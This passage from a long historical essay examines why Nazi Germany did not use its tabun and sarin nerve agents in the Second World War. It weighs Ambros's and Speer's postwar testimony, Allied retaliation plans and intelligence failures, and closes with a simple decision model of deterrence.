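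Speer's memoirs support part of this. He writes that Hitler had always rejected gas warfare, and he names Ley and Goebbels among those who wanted it. Speer had little to gain from crediting Hitler with restraint, although by 1970 he could have known what Ambros had told the court. His discussion of tabun does not help establish what happened at the conference.

Walters raises the possibility that Ambros invented the meeting to win the court's favour. This seems unlikely, because Ambros gave a date and a place and named Speer, who was alive in Allied custody and could have contradicted him. The setting he described, an hour at the end of a long armaments agenda, is also rather mundane for an invention. The exact wording is less certain. Although the trial record puts the exchange in quotation marks, the words are Ambros's recollection, translated from German. A distinction as fine as the one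 between "known" and "possessed" may come partly from the interpreter.

A document from 1943 would be better evidence than further analysis of the testimony. The most promising place to look is the record of Hitler's conferences with Speer, which Boelcke (1969) published in *Deutschlands Rüstung im Zweiten Weltkrieg*. An entry confirming that gas was discussed on the day Ambros gave would be valuable, and a note on the expansion of tabun output would be more so. HistoryNet, Walters and von Hippel do not cite these records, and their versions of the exchange about tabun all follow what Ambros said in court.

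Dinan's D-Day article puts the meeting in the autumn of 1943, which is almost certainly an error. The article's argument was circulating by May 2010, when Oneindia's *Allies would lost Second World War had Hitler used deadly nerve gas* (2010) reported it, and later accounts of Dinan's research by Walters and HistoryNet both give May 1943. Dinan's article also dates the Normandy landings to 4 June 1944, two days early. The date of the meeting matters because an autumn meeting would have come after the bombing of Hamburg in July 1943, by which time Hitler had a much more vivid idea of what Allied bombers loaded with gas could do.

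### Dinan's case that Ambros lied

Dinan thinks that Ambros may have deceived Hitler on purpose. His evidence is that he could find no paper on tabun from around 1902, and that Ambros, as a member of IG Farben's board, must have known the patents were secret. According to HistoryNet, Dinan also thinks that Speer opposed using gas and brought Ambros to the meeting so that the two of them could talk Hitler out of it. Walters also argues that Ambros, one of Germany's most eminent chemists, could hardly have confused a 1937 patent with a 1902 publication.

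Dinan is less certain than these summaries suggest. In the D-Day article, he writes that nobody can know whether Ambros deliberately misled Hitler or believed what he said.

The argument about 1902 is the weaker part of the case. Dinan's search found neither tabun nor any similarly poisonous chemical, but it could easily have missed Michaelis's work at Rostock, because he and his students never noticed that their compound was poisonous. If Ambros had invented a date, it would be a remarkable coincidence that he chose one between 1901 and 1903, when the nearest real publications appeared. He more likely half remembered something he had read or heard.

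Ambros may have heard of the article through his work at IG Farben. To patent a compound, a company has to argue that it is new, so somebody at the firm probably looked for earlier publications before it applied in 1937. That person would have known what tabun was and could have recognised how close Michaelis had come to it. This is a guess, but it would explain how a reference to an obscure article reached a board member in a slightly garbled form.

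Ambros's eminence is weaker evidence than Walters thinks. Ambros told the court that he was an ethylene chemist and had come to poison gas through that field, which has nothing to do with organophosphates. Speer called him IG Farben's best-qualified chemist in a letter to Heinrich Himmler in July 1944, but the achievement he praised was synthetic rubber. Ambros ran the factory that made tabun, but Schrader had discovered it, and Ambros could have run the factory without knowing the literature of 1902.

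Ambros's statement about the patents is harder to explain away. He was so close to the work that sarin was partly named after him. According to von Hippel, the name combines letters from Schrader, Ambros and two army men, Rüdiger and van der Linde. Ambros can hardly have thought that anyone abroad could order a copy of the patent. His statement to Hitler was literally true, since the patents existed, but it was misleading unless he also mentioned that they were secret, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he did.

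There is an innocent explanation, but it is fairly weak. Before the war IG Farben had agreements with American companies to exchange patents and technical information. A director who knew how much had been shared might reasonably have worried that it included something about the new compounds. Ambros may also have known that a patent application existed without knowing exactly who had been allowed to see it, since patents were the responsibility of another board member, August von Knieriem, who chaired the company's patent committee. But there is no sign that the nerve agents were part of any exchange, and everything else Ambros did with tabun was secret.

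A deliberate lie by Ambros would also have been risky. Representatives of the General Staff were in the room, and the army had controlled the tabun programme from the beginning. If asked, its specialists could have checked the claim about 1902 in a library, and they knew that the army had insisted on keeping the patents secret.

Ambros may not have needed to lie. If SIPRI is right that the belief in Allied nerve agents went back to 1940, he was telling Hitler what many German specialists already thought. Hitler's belief in a German monopoly, which happened to be correct, would then have been the more surprising view at the meeting.

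The trial gives another reason to doubt the deception. If Ambros had lied to Hitler to prevent a gas war, saying so in 1948 would have helped him more than almost anything else he could tell the court. Instead he insisted that he had reported objectively and had justified reasons for what he said. He may have hidden a lie because he was afraid that other Germans would see him as a traitor, or because he did not want to admit to a court that he was a good liar. Speer's memoirs are a similar problem for Dinan's theory. They describe at some length how he ignored or obstructed Hitler's orders, and a successful plot to keep Hitler from using nerve gas would have been his best example, but the passage on tabun does not mention one.

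Those who doubt that Ambros would lie for humanitarian reasons usually point to his record. Walters quotes a letter of April 1941 in which he praised the "really excellent" operation of the concentration camp at Auschwitz, and the tribunal later sentenced him to eight years in prison for his part in slave labour. This record makes an attack of conscience hard to believe, but self-interest would have been enough to make him choose arguments that would discourage Hitler from using gas, whether or not he believed them. He managed large chemical plants at Ludwigshafen and Oppau on the Rhine, and Churchill had promised to answer German gas in kind.

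Ambros probably believed that other countries could have tabun or could soon make it, and made the evidence sound stronger than it was. The date of 1902 looks like an honest mistake, but he seems to have left out an inconvenient detail when he cited the patents. His account was neither the merciful lie of the magazine headline nor the objective report he described to the court.

### The judge who gave him credit

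In the official volume of the trial's judgments, a sentence on a page about IG Farben's work on poison gas reads as if the Nuernberg Military Tribunal had accepted Ambros's account. According to that sentence, Ambros "may be credited" with a part in "dissuading Hitler" from using gas.

That sentence comes from a separate opinion by one of the judges, Paul M. Hebert, not from the tribunal. In the *Concurring Opinion of Judge Hebert on the Charges of Crimes Against Peace* (1948), filed on 28 December 1948, five months after the verdict, Hebert agreed with his colleagues that the defendants should be acquitted of planning and waging aggressive war, but objected to several of the conclusions on which they had based the acquittal. He had already said so in the *Statement of Judge Hebert* when the judgment was read out. He also dissented from part of the ruling on slave labour.

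Hebert was critical of the defendants, so his favourable remark about Ambros carries more weight than one from a sympathetic judge would. He thought the evidence showed that they had supported the Nazi regime and helped to arm it on a gigantic scale with reckless disregard for the consequences, even if it did not prove that they knew Hitler was planning aggressive war. The remark appears among pages of detail on the company's contribution to German rearmament. Just below it, Hebert notes an estimate that by December 1942 IG Farben was responsible for 90 per cent of Germany's poison gas capacity.

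Hebert's remark still isn't independent evidence. He cites documents for many of the figures around it but nothing for the remark itself, and he had heard the case in which Ambros described the conference. His most likely source is therefore the testimony that the remark seems to confirm. He is also cautious, saying that Ambros "may" deserve credit, and only for taking part. His word "dissuading", however, goes further than Ambros had gone in court, where Ambros testified that Hitler did not want to use gas in the first place.

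## Renewed pressure to use gas in 1944 and 1945

The question of using gas remained open after the conference of May 1943. Nazi party leaders called for its use in 1944, when Germany was losing on every front, and again in February 1945, after the bombing of Dresden. In their recorded objections, opponents talked about bombers rather than arguing that the Allies probably had nerve agents too.

### Fear of an Allied gas attack

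From 1943, German gas specialists saw an Allied gas attack as a real danger. They told Mills's team that Wa Prüf 9 needed more staff that year as a result, and that protection took up an even larger share of its work. The branch grew slightly again in 1944, and the new staff went mainly to the defensive side.

Germans had feared gas on the battlefield earlier in the war. General Ochsner, whom SIPRI quotes, recalled thinking in the autumn of 1941 and again in the summer of 1942 that Soviet troops might use gas to hold their fortified lines. This is hard to reconcile with the specialists' recollection that gas warfare had seemed improbable before 1943, unless they meant an attack on Germany itself.

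The design of German gas masks is only weak evidence that the specialists did not expect Allied nerve agents. According to Mills, fear of high concentrations of two cyanide gases, both already known in the First World War, strongly influenced the filter's design. Germany made about eight million canisters of a new type to stop one of these gases, though some of the Germans whom Mills's team met thought this a mistake, because the canister unbalanced the mask and gave more protection than anyone needed. The evidence is weak because the specialists thought an ordinary respirator already stopped tabun, so they had no reason to redesign the filter for it.

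Germany's fear of Allied first use was reasonable. After the first V-1 flying bombs hit London in June 1944, the British proposed using gas on the launching sites. According to SIPRI, the Allies rejected the proposal partly because it would have diverted aircraft from the invasion of France.

That invasion also gave Germany perhaps its best military reason to use gas. General Omar Bradley, who led the American ground forces in the landings, wrote afterwards that even a light sprinkling of a lingering gas on Omaha Beach would have cost his troops their foothold. He had expected deadly retaliation on German cities if Germany used gas, but had worried that Hitler might use it anyway. SIPRI mentions reports that Germany issued orders to use gas in Normandy and then cancelled them "for a variety of reasons". It does not give those reasons, so the reports do not help determine which German belief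 mattered.

### The proposal of August 1944

According to the trial record, which the history website PHDN has put online, Ambros told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that Speer summoned him in August 1944 after another suggestion from "the people who wanted gas warfare". He did not describe the suggestion, saying only that the situation was exactly the same as before and that he again took the attitude of a technical expert. He said Speer agreed with him, and so it was "again possible to prevent the use of this terrible weapon".

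It is unclear what Ambros argued. If "exactly the same" covered his arguments, he again told Speer that tabun was probably known abroad and that other countries would soon copy it. August 1944 would then be the only known occasion after the 1943 conference when someone used foreign knowledge of nerve agents as an argument against gas. But Ambros was probably describing his general stance, since his lawyer had just asked whether the advocates of gas had tried to win his help. Speer had also been at the conference and did not need to hear the case again.

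In May 1943, a warning that the Allies would copy tabun was a good reason for caution, because the war might last long enough for them to do it. By August 1944, the Allies were breaking out of Normandy and the Red Army had destroyed some twenty-five German divisions. Anyone who expected the war to end within a year had little to fear from Allied factories that did not yet exist. The belief that the Allies would copy tabun was therefore a much weaker reason for caution, but the belief that they would retaliate was a somewhat stronger one, because Allied bombers were now reaching German industry almost at will.

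Ambros did not know Ley, Goebbels or Bormann, so he must have learned from somebody else that they were the ones who advocated using gas. Speer had already named the same three in open court in 1946, so Ambros's account does not independently confirm Speer's.

### Party leaders and generals in the autumn

Speer gives the fullest account of the pressure that autumn. On the way to a meeting in Sonthofen, Bavaria, Ley invited him into his private railway car, where they drank strong wine. Ley, a chemist by profession, had heard about the new gas. He insisted, stammering, that Hitler had to use it now, before it was too late, and that Speer must persuade him. Speer writes that he said nothing. Goebbels meanwhile questioned some of Speer's associates in the chemical industry about the gas and then urged Hitler to use it.

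Hitler seems to have been tempted to use gas. At a conference on the military situation, he hinted that it might stop the Soviet advance and speculated that the West would accept gas warfare in the east because Britain and the United States now had an interest in stopping the Russians. Nobody voiced agreement, and he did not return to the subject.

If Speer remembered the remark correctly, it is the best evidence of what Hitler was thinking in late 1944. Churchill had promised in 1942 to treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on Britain, and Hitler was looking for a reason to think that this promise no longer held. He was concerned with whether the western Allies would be willing to retaliate, and he does not seem to have discussed which gases they would use. That fits the reprisal belief well. He could also have believed that the Allies had nerve agents, but the remark makes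 sense without that belief.

It is less clear why the generals stayed silent. Speer writes that they "undoubtedly" feared the unpredictable consequences, but this is his guess.

Hitler also ordered a hurried programme to give the whole population gas masks, and put Brandt in charge of it. Production rose to more than 2.3 million masks a month, but equipping the cities would still take a long time, and party offices published advice on makeshift protection. Hitler said he feared an Allied gas attack, while Brandt suspected he was preparing to attack first. In either case, the programme shows that someone expected gas attacks on German cities.

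SIPRI notes that overall control of Germany's gas weapons had passed that summer from Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, head of the armed forces high command, to Brandt. It suggests that this shift from the army to the party may have made the use of gas more likely. This is plausible, but Brandt's own suspicions make it unlikely that he was eager to use gas.

### What Speer told the court in 1946

Speer had been much more specific about the generals on 21 June 1946, when he testified before the International Military Tribunal, the Allied court that tried him with other leading Nazis. Robert Jackson, the American chief prosecutor, asked him who else had advocated gas warfare. According to Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer*, he first said that "all sensible Army people" had rejected it as "utterly insane" because, given Allied air superiority, it would soon have brought catastrophe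 on German cities, which were completely unprotected.

He said the advocates were a very small political circle, "always the same three": Ley, Goebbels and Bormann. He added Hermann Fegelein, an SS general at Hitler's headquarters, and was unsure about Himmler. The date of their first discussions is slightly uncertain. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946) has Goebbels and Ley talking about intensifying the war effort in April 1944, while the text on Famous Trials dates this to the autumn. Both versions date the talk of tabun and sarin to the autumn, a little later than the meeting Ambros described.

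Jackson then asked whether Speer's own reasons were the same as the army's. Speer replied that those were not his only reasons. He said that the war was clearly lost, that Germany must not commit international crimes that others could hold against its people afterwards, and that this consideration had decided the matter.

Speer was on trial for his life, and this second reason helped him because it made him look like a man who had been thinking about law and Germany's future while fanatics planned a massacre. He also risked nothing by blaming the advocates of gas, since Goebbels and Fegelein were dead, Ley had killed himself in prison, and Bormann was missing.

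The argument about air superiority is more credible because Speer raised it before Jackson did, attributed it to other people, and made the generals look prudent rather than humane. *War Crime Trials* (1946), in New Zealand's Grey River Argus, reported it similarly, as a fear of "much heavier retaliation". *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) also concludes that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces, but it gives weight to Germany's early victories and shortage of raw materials too. Speer's claim that no soldier favoured gas is probably too sweeping, since he can hardly have known what every senior officer thought.

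### Did Speer stop the gas factories?

Speer also told the court that he had sabotaged gas production. He said that about three factories were making tabun and sarin at full speed until November 1944, when he heard rumours that Germany might use the gases. He had already written to Hitler in October for permission to stop production, arguing that air raids had made the necessary chemicals scarce. Hitler refused, but Speer cut off the chemicals anyway, and production stopped around the turn of the year.

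Speer's memoirs give a less heroic account. He says that he sent the October letter to Keitel, and that tabun production had to stop on 1 November because the chemical industry had run out of basic materials. By his account, Keitel obtained an order from Hitler to continue production, but Speer ignored it and distributed the chemicals as he pleased. But he adds that such orders no longer had anything to do with reality.

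The two accounts are partly compatible. A footnote in the memoirs shows that in October 1944 Germany was still making the two scarcest chemicals, one at about half the rate of 1943 and the other at about a quarter. The shortage was real, but Speer exaggerated it when he wrote in his letter that Germany was quite out of them. This supports his claim that he used the shortage as an excuse. But in the same letter he dated the fall in tabun output to that summer's bombing, so the factories can't have been running at full speed until November. The gas specialists also told Mills's team of a struggle against raw material difficulties. Most likely the bombing had already crippled production, and Speer chose not to restore it.

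None of this would have kept Germany from using gas, so if Speer wanted to prevent a gas attack, stopping the factories in November was a poor way to do it. Germany already had thousands of tons of tabun, and Speer himself thought its total stock of gas was larger than Britain's.

In the Nuremberg Trials Project's record of his testimony, Speer describes a plan to kill Hitler, Goebbels and Bormann by gassing Hitler's bunker in Berlin, which he abandoned after finding that Hitler had ordered a change to the building. A witness named Stahl stated in writing that Speer had asked for poison gas for this purpose in mid-February 1945. Speer told Jackson that the idea came from his fear that Germany might use gas. His account suggests that he still thought this possible in 1945, but it does not include any argument he made to Hitler against using gas.

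### The Geneva Convention in February 1945

SIPRI reports that after Allied bombers destroyed Dresden in mid-February 1945, Goebbels demanded the use of nerve agents against the British in revenge, though it is not clear how he meant to deliver them. He also proposed that Germany leave the Geneva Convention of 1929. That treaty protected prisoners of war, while the separate Geneva Protocol covered gas, so leaving the convention would not in itself have meant using gas. When Jackson asked whether gas was part of the proposal, Speer said that he could not tell from his own observation. He knew only from associates of Ley and Goebbels that the two were discussing tabun and sarin.

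Hitler took the idea of leaving seriously. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Extracts from minutes of Hitler conference on 19.2.45* (1946) records that he asked Admiral Karl Dönitz, the commander of the navy, for his opinion. Hitler reasoned that the western powers were breaking international law by bombing civilians, and that Germany should show it would fight with every means. Dönitz thought the disadvantages outweighed the advantages, and said it would be better to carry out whatever measures seemed necessary without warning, and to save face.

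General Alfred Jodl, the armed forces' chief of operations, agreed, and wrote a report for Hitler two days later. The Nuremberg Trials Project's transcript records a British prosecutor reading its conclusion aloud at Jodl's trial in June 1946. Jodl mainly argued that Germany would be repeating its mistake of 1914, when it had openly declared war and so taken the blame for the war. He told the court that Hitler would have dismissed a moral or legal argument as "empty talk". According to Speer, the military leaders' resistance defeated Goebbels's proposal.

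The passages that the prosecutor read from the minutes and from Jodl's report do not mention gas. But he described the report as weighing whether to repudiate various international agreements, which could well have included the Geneva Protocol. The full report is therefore a promising place to look for a written German argument about gas from the last months of the war.

### Arguments that nobody recorded

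None of the German documents of 1944 and 1945 quoted in this testimony or in Speer's memoirs mentions Allied nerve agents. The surviving objections to using gas come from what Speer and Ambros said after the war. For these years, they spelled out only two, Speer's concern about war crimes and the expectation that Allied bombers would retaliate against German cities. Speer came closest to expressing a belief that the Allies had nerve agents when he told Jackson that both sides had researched every chemical weapon they could think of, because neither knew who would start using them.

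This silence should be interpreted as cautiously as the supposed silence of the Allied journals. A general who feared retaliation from the air may have imagined the bombers carrying tabun, but not said so if his colleagues assumed the same. By 1946 Speer may also have learned that the Allies had no nerve agents, and would then have had little reason to volunteer that German experts had been wrong. Still, the threat of bombers carrying mustard gas is enough to explain the generals' objection.

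Even the fear of reprisal does not fully explain why Hitler did not use gas at the end of the war. SIPRI judges that this fear was losing much of its influence on the more extreme party leaders, whose cities were already in ruins. In a letter of 29 March 1945, which he later read out in court, Speer reminded Hitler of saying eleven days earlier that if the war was lost, the nation would perish too, and that there was no need to preserve even what it would require for the most primitive existence. If Hitler believed this, he had little reason to protect German cities from gas attacks in reprisal.

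## What the Allies had and what they failed to detect

The retaliation that German generals feared was a serious threat by 1944, but it was partly a bluff when Churchill and Roosevelt warned of it in 1942. Kleber and Birdsell (1966), in *The Chemical Warfare Service*, a volume of the US Army's official history, conclude that the Americans could not have carried out the swift retaliation Roosevelt threatened that year. According to Army documents cited by SIPRI, the United States had a total of 1,250 tons of mustard gas in May 1942, about an eighth of what Germany had when the war began.

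### Gas and bombers

The United States did not authorise even token shipments of gas to Europe until January 1943. For most of the year from July 1942, American plans for retaliation there depended on British supplies, which were also limited. Britain had the factories, but a shortage of containers had almost stopped production. It agreed to give the American air force about 6,500 phosgene bombs, among other weapons, but delivered only small quantities in 1942.

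American gas began to arrive in bulk in the second half of 1943. Kleber and Birdsell count more than 205,000 gas-filled bombs in American storage in the European theatre at the end of that year. By April 1945 there were about 356,000, holding nearly 17,000 tons of gas, and tanks and drums held another 8,200 tons. Artillery and mortar shells added only about 2,500 tons, because the Americans meant to retaliate mainly from the air.

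The Allies had more than enough aircraft to drop their gas bombs. In 1944 the US Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from England, dropped an average of nearly 5,200 tons of incendiaries a month. Incendiaries made up about a seventh of its bombs, so its total was around 36,000 tons a month. All the American gas bombs in Europe in April 1945 would have weighed roughly the same, so the Eighth Air Force alone could have dropped them in about a month.

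Poison gas was in short supply. American planners assumed 14 days of retaliation from the air, though one headquarters assumed 21. In May 1944 they estimated that bringing over more of the main gas bomb would take 45 days. The heads of the American chemical service were confident that aircraft and fast ships could bring supplies in time, but nobody had tried it.

SIPRI gives wartime stocks of 135,000 tons for the United States and about 35,000 for Britain, which together are more than twice the usual estimates for Germany. The British figure is estimated from the weight of weapons that Britain dumped at sea after the war. But most of the American gas was still in the United States, so a German general worrying about the next two weeks had to consider only the gas in England. Two weeks of gas attacks on cities short of masks would have been enough to justify the generals' fears.

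### Plans for retaliation

The Allies considered starting gas warfare but decided against it. Rear-Admiral Sir Anthony Buzzard, who sat on the British committee that studied the question in 1943, later recalled that this was mainly because German gas on the Normandy beaches would have been decisive, while adding gas to the bombing of Germany would not. The Allies therefore had more to lose from a gas war than Germany did, at least until their armies were ashore.

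In May 1944, less than a month before the landings, American commanders thought a German gas attack likely enough to order gas bombs sent to operational airfields, which would have let bombers retaliate within 24 hours. Neither side used gas during the invasion, and the Americans made no new preparations for retaliation that autumn. In December 1944 and again near the end of the war, they worried that Germany might use gas as a last resort, but they did no more than build up stocks.

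Germany had evidence that the Allies had mustard gas in Europe. After an American ship carrying the gas exploded at Bari in December 1943, Roosevelt and the British War Cabinet approved Eisenhower's orders to censor the news, but it leaked. According to von Hippel, the Allied military chiefs then announced that they would not use gas first but were "fully prepared to retaliate", and did not deny the accident. Churchill had feared that the disaster would help German propaganda, but it also publicized the Allied threat to retaliate.

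### Rumours of a nerve gas

An American intelligence bulletin used the right name for the German weapon almost three years before anyone captured it. Tactical and Technical Trends' *Nerve Gas* (1942), published by the US War Department that June, passed on unconfirmed reports that the Germans had used a so-called nerve gas in Russia. The army's Chemical Warfare Service commented that American chemists knew of no agent with such properties that was practical to make, but it was still investigating because the rumours were so persistent.

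The item's most easily checked claim, that Germany had used nerve agents in Russia, was false. An analyst who looked for victims and found none had good reason to distrust the rest.

Implausible reports must have made the true ones harder to believe. *German Chemical Warfare Notes*, published in the same bulletin, *Tactical and Technical Trends*, in May 1943, described an "uncanny" smoke that destroyed the lungs and that the Germans used only on Hitler's orders. It also described a jar that produced a mist in two minutes. People inside the mist could supposedly see each other perfectly, while those outside saw only fog. SIPRI says that Allied intelligence often received reports of new German gases with astounding properties and rated their reliability as low.

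The Germans also left very little for the Allies to find. They kept their gas weapons inside Germany throughout the war, for fear that a desperate local commander might use them without permission. This also protected the secret of tabun, since no Allied soldier could pick up a tabun shell in Africa, Italy or France. Allied troops had, however, been capturing German masks and detectors for years, so Mills's team knew a good deal about them before it reached Lüneburg Heath. The about 1,100 people employed at the three main German establishments for gas research and testing had worked well behind the front.

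### The prisoner from Tunisia

The Allies had their best chance to learn about tabun in 1943, when a German chemist captured in Tunisia told British interrogators about a new gas. *Weapons of Fear*, the Wilson Quarterly's review of Jonathan Tucker's history *War of Nerves*, calls him an officer with personal knowledge of the German programme. British Army intelligence sent Britain a detailed report of the interrogation, but officials there took no action.

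The fighting in Tunisia ended in mid-May 1943, so the Allies probably already held the prisoner when Ambros told Hitler that tabun was known abroad. Ambros's claim would soon have been true if anyone in Britain had believed the report.

The British were in an unusually good position to judge the prisoner's report because they were developing DFP, a weaker poison that acts on the body in the same way. With little effort, they could have shown the report to the chemists working on DFP or searched the German journals, where Lange and von Krueger had described the effects of related compounds in 1932. Officials might have put the report aside because they had heard about miraculous German gases before, and because a prisoner can exaggerate to impress or frighten his captors. But this prisoner had worked in the programme, which made him a much better source than a rumour from the Russian front.

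A harsher explanation is that the British and Americans were arrogant. On this view, their intelligence services missed several opportunities to identify the German programme because they assumed their own countries were ahead in chemical warfare. The American comment of 1942 fits this view well, since it was based on using what American chemists knew how to make as a guide to what German chemists could make.

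The reports that the Allies did take seriously lend some further support to this view. Before the invasion, their intelligence agencies reported stocks of German gas in France, which turned out not to exist. Allied experts were also preoccupied with the possibility that Germany had developed dichloroformoxime, which it had not. They already knew about this compound, and apparently found it easier to believe in than the unfamiliar gas that Germany did have.

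This might have been ordinary caution, since a familiar gas is usually the safer guess. The Chemical Warfare Service also kept investigating the rumours of a nerve gas, which it probably would not have done if it had been certain of American superiority. Kleber and Birdsell give a more mundane reason for the American failure, which is that the army had no active intelligence agency before the war and its staff could not meet the demand for technical intelligence until late in the conflict. Arrogance is therefore only part of the explanation, but it is the most plausible reason for ignoring the prisoner.

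### Gas precautions on D-Day

The men who landed in Normandy were well prepared for mustard gas. Under the American plan, every soldier wore outer clothing treated with chemicals to resist gas, and carried a mask, eyeshields, protective covers and ointment. Most also had a paper sleeve band that detected gas. Shortly after the landings, the chemical adviser at Eisenhower's headquarters wrote that Britain held enough masks "to cover the faces of all Europe and Asia".

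Dinan, by contrast, writes that American soldiers had only a mask and no rubber clothing, and that General Bernard Montgomery was so sure Germany had no important new gases that he had his British and Canadian troops leave all their gas equipment in England. Dinan may be right about the rubber, but he leaves out the treated clothing, and Kleber and Birdsell worked from the supply records. His claim about Montgomery needs better evidence than an anniversary article. The order to have gas bombs ready within 24 hours also shows that Allied commanders had not ruled out a gas attack, though they had failed to foresee what kind of gas it might involve.

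These precautions would have given uncertain protection against tabun. The German specialists thought an ordinary respirator stopped it, so soldiers who got their masks on in time would have had a fair chance. But tabun can also enter through the skin, and the Allies had never seen it, so they could not have tested their clothing or ointment against it. They had designed their detectors for other gases, so the first warning might well have been men complaining of dim sight and tight chests.

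If Germany had used nerve agents on the Normandy beaches, Allied doctors would not have known what they were treating, and no one on their side could have told them. Even at Bari, medical staff were at first unaware that the casualties had been exposed to mustard gas, although every army had known of it since 1917 and their own side had shipped it there. They wrapped men soaked in it in blankets and gave them warm tea. Von Hippel counts at least 617 injured servicemen, of whom 83 died, and says that secrecy about the shipment made the injuries worse.

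### What the Allies found in 1945

The Allies captured their first tabun weapons in April 1945, weeks before the German surrender. Mills's team worked on Lüneburg Heath from 23 April until early June. It found crates of equipment, many still packed, which the Germans had moved there from the army's gas laboratory at Spandau as the fighting neared Berlin. A Canadian laboratory helped the team examine the contents of shells and bombs and work out what their markings meant. Almost all the German witnesses cooperated, and the Allies, who had heard only doubtful rumours for years, could now question the head of Wa Prüf 9.

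According to SIPRI, American forces alone captured nearly 103,000 tons of German chemical weapons of all kinds, including the weight of the casings. They shipped about 30,000 tons out of Germany and destroyed or sank most of the rest.

The Wilson Quarterly reports that the Red Army captured the tabun works at Dyhernfurth almost intact, and that this and the discovery of the German programme set off a chemical arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War. The only account of the Soviet reaction is Dinan's statement in HistoryNet that the troops who overran the plant were astonished. Soldiers would probably have been astonished to find a secret chemical works whatever their own country had, so this is poor evidence of what Soviet chemists knew.

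Better evidence would be useful, because the Germans had feared Soviet gas more than that of any other Allied country. They thought the Soviet Union must have nerve agents because Kazan had a long-established school of organophosphate chemistry. This was a better argument than a gap in the journals, since Kazan at least had chemists who could have done the work.

### Two opposite mistakes

The Allies had no nerve agents and did not believe that Germany had any. Germany did have them, and wrongly believed that the Allies did too. Mirror-imaging probably contributed to both mistakes, since each side judged the other's research by its own. German experts took the unusual charcoal in captured Allied masks, which was meant to stop hydrogen cyanide, as a sign that the Allies were working on a new kind of gas.

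Churchill's willingness to consider using gas against Germany in the summer of 1944 is the clearest sign that tabun deterred nobody. With V-weapons threatening London, he told his military chiefs that he might ask them to "drench Germany with poison gas", and that Britain could attack the cities of the Ruhr so heavily that most of their people would need constant medical attention. He wanted sensible people to study the idea "in cold blood". The chiefs opposed it, and he gave way. Von Hippel describes the proposed attacks as retaliatory, but they would have been retaliation for V-weapons, and Britain would have been the first to use gas. Churchill did not know that Germany had thousands of tons of tabun.

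Germany's older gases did restrain the Allies. General George Marshall, the wartime head of the US Army, reportedly said in 1947 that the United States had not used gas against Japan mainly because the British feared that Germany would then use it on England. Hermann Göring told his interrogators that Germany would have done so. The British were thinking of the gases they knew about, so they would have been just as afraid if Schrader had never discovered tabun.

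The Allies had worked hard to make Germany fear their bombers, using public warnings and stocks of gas. They had done nothing to make Germany believe in Allied nerve agents, and could not have tried to create or protect that belief, because they did not know there was anything to bluff about. If a German agent had found out in 1944 that British and American laboratories had nothing like tabun, the Allies would have lost whatever protection the mistake gave them without knowing it.

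## How far the mistaken belief explains German restraint

Germany's mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents helped the Allies only if Germany's other reasons for not using gas would not have been enough without it.

### When the belief could have been decisive

A small model makes this exact. Let B be what Germany expected to gain from using gas first, and C what it expected to lose when the Allies retaliated with mustard gas and their other familiar gases. Let N be the extra loss if the Allies had nerve agents as well, and p the chance, as Germany saw it, that they did. Using gas then pays only if

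B > C + pN

If Germany had known that the Allies had no nerve agents, p would have been zero, and using gas would have been worthwhile whenever B was greater than C. The mistaken belief therefore changes Germany's decision only when B lies between C and C + pN. If B is lower, Germany refrains even without the belief, and if B is higher, Germany uses gas despite it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 10, C is 6, N is 8 and p is 0.6. Germany's expected loss is 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 10.8, which is more than B, so it refrains. If it knew the Allies had no nerve agents, it would expect to lose only 6 and would attack, so in this example the mistake alone prevents a gas war. Germany must also be fairly confident in its mistaken belief, because with these numbers it attacks if it puts the chance of Allied nerve agents below one half.

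If C rises to 12 and nothing else changes, Germany would lose more from the familiar gases alone than it could gain, so it refrains whatever it believes about nerve agents.

In the third case, C is again 6 and Germany knows that the Allies have no nerve agents, so p is zero. But it sees a 90 per cent chance that they would copy its weapon later, which would add 5 to Germany's loss. The expected loss is 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5, and Germany still refrains because of the imitation belief.

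German officials could hold both beliefs at once, as Ambros seems to have done when he advised Hitler in May 1943. Allies who already have a nerve agent don't need to copy one, so the harm from imitation applies only to the 40 per cent chance that they lack it. The total is then 6 + 4.8 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 12.6. Correcting the mistake lowers it to 10.5, so the mistake changes the decision only if B lies between those two figures. That range is less than half as wide as in the first case, so the mistake mattered less the more Germany feared imitation.

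The quantities were also connected. German gas would have fallen mainly on soldiers with respirators, while Allied gas would have fallen on cities where millions of people had none. A German planner could therefore have expected little gain from using tabun and terrible harm if the Allies used it. That makes N large, which widens the range in which the mistake matters. But it also makes B small, perhaps smaller than C, in which case the mistake makes no difference.

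### Bombers, masks and horses

The best-documented restraint is the fear of reprisal from the air. At Nuremberg, Speer said the generals feared it, and SIPRI quotes General Ochsner making much the same argument about using gas on Russian partisans, who could not have retaliated with gas themselves. As the German advance in Russia stalled, partisans threatened the army's supply lines, and some Germans suggested using gas in the tunnels and caves where the partisans hid. Ochsner was sure this would have worked and saved German lives. But he thought it would also have given Germany's enemies "a good excuse also to use gas" on every front and perhaps against Germany itself, just as Germany was losing the means to retaliate.

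Ochsner did not mention Allied nerve agents in this passage. Like Speer, he may have left out a fear that looked foolish by 1948, when he was writing. Even so, he evidently thought the argument was complete without it.

By 1945, 25 million German civilians still had no gas mask, despite faster production. The petrol shortage had made the army increasingly dependent on horses, and there was not enough rubber to make masks for them all. German leaders felt this weakness strongly, according to a report of Göring's interrogation cited by SIPRI. Germany was also short of protective clothing and decontaminants, so it stood to suffer even in a gas war confined to the battlefield.

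By 1944 Allied plans called for two raids within 48 hours of a German gas attack, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas. *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), a study of Britain's chemical weapons programme, argues that scholars have not fully acknowledged how close the Allies came to starting gas warfare themselves. This complicates the case for deterrence a little, because Germany had less to gain from holding back if it expected the Allies to use gas anyway.

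The Allies might also have retaliated without gas. Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017) quotes the toxicologist David Moore, who thinks Hitler expected retaliation, "if not in kind". This would make C large even without Allied gas. The explanation is more convincing for 1940 than for 1944, when the Allies were already bombing German cities about as hard as they could and had little left to threaten except gas.

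Fear of Allied bombers explains German restraint better in the second half of the war than in the first. Until about mid-1943 Germany was better placed than the Allies to attack cities with gas, so its earlier restraint needs another explanation.

### An army with little use for gas

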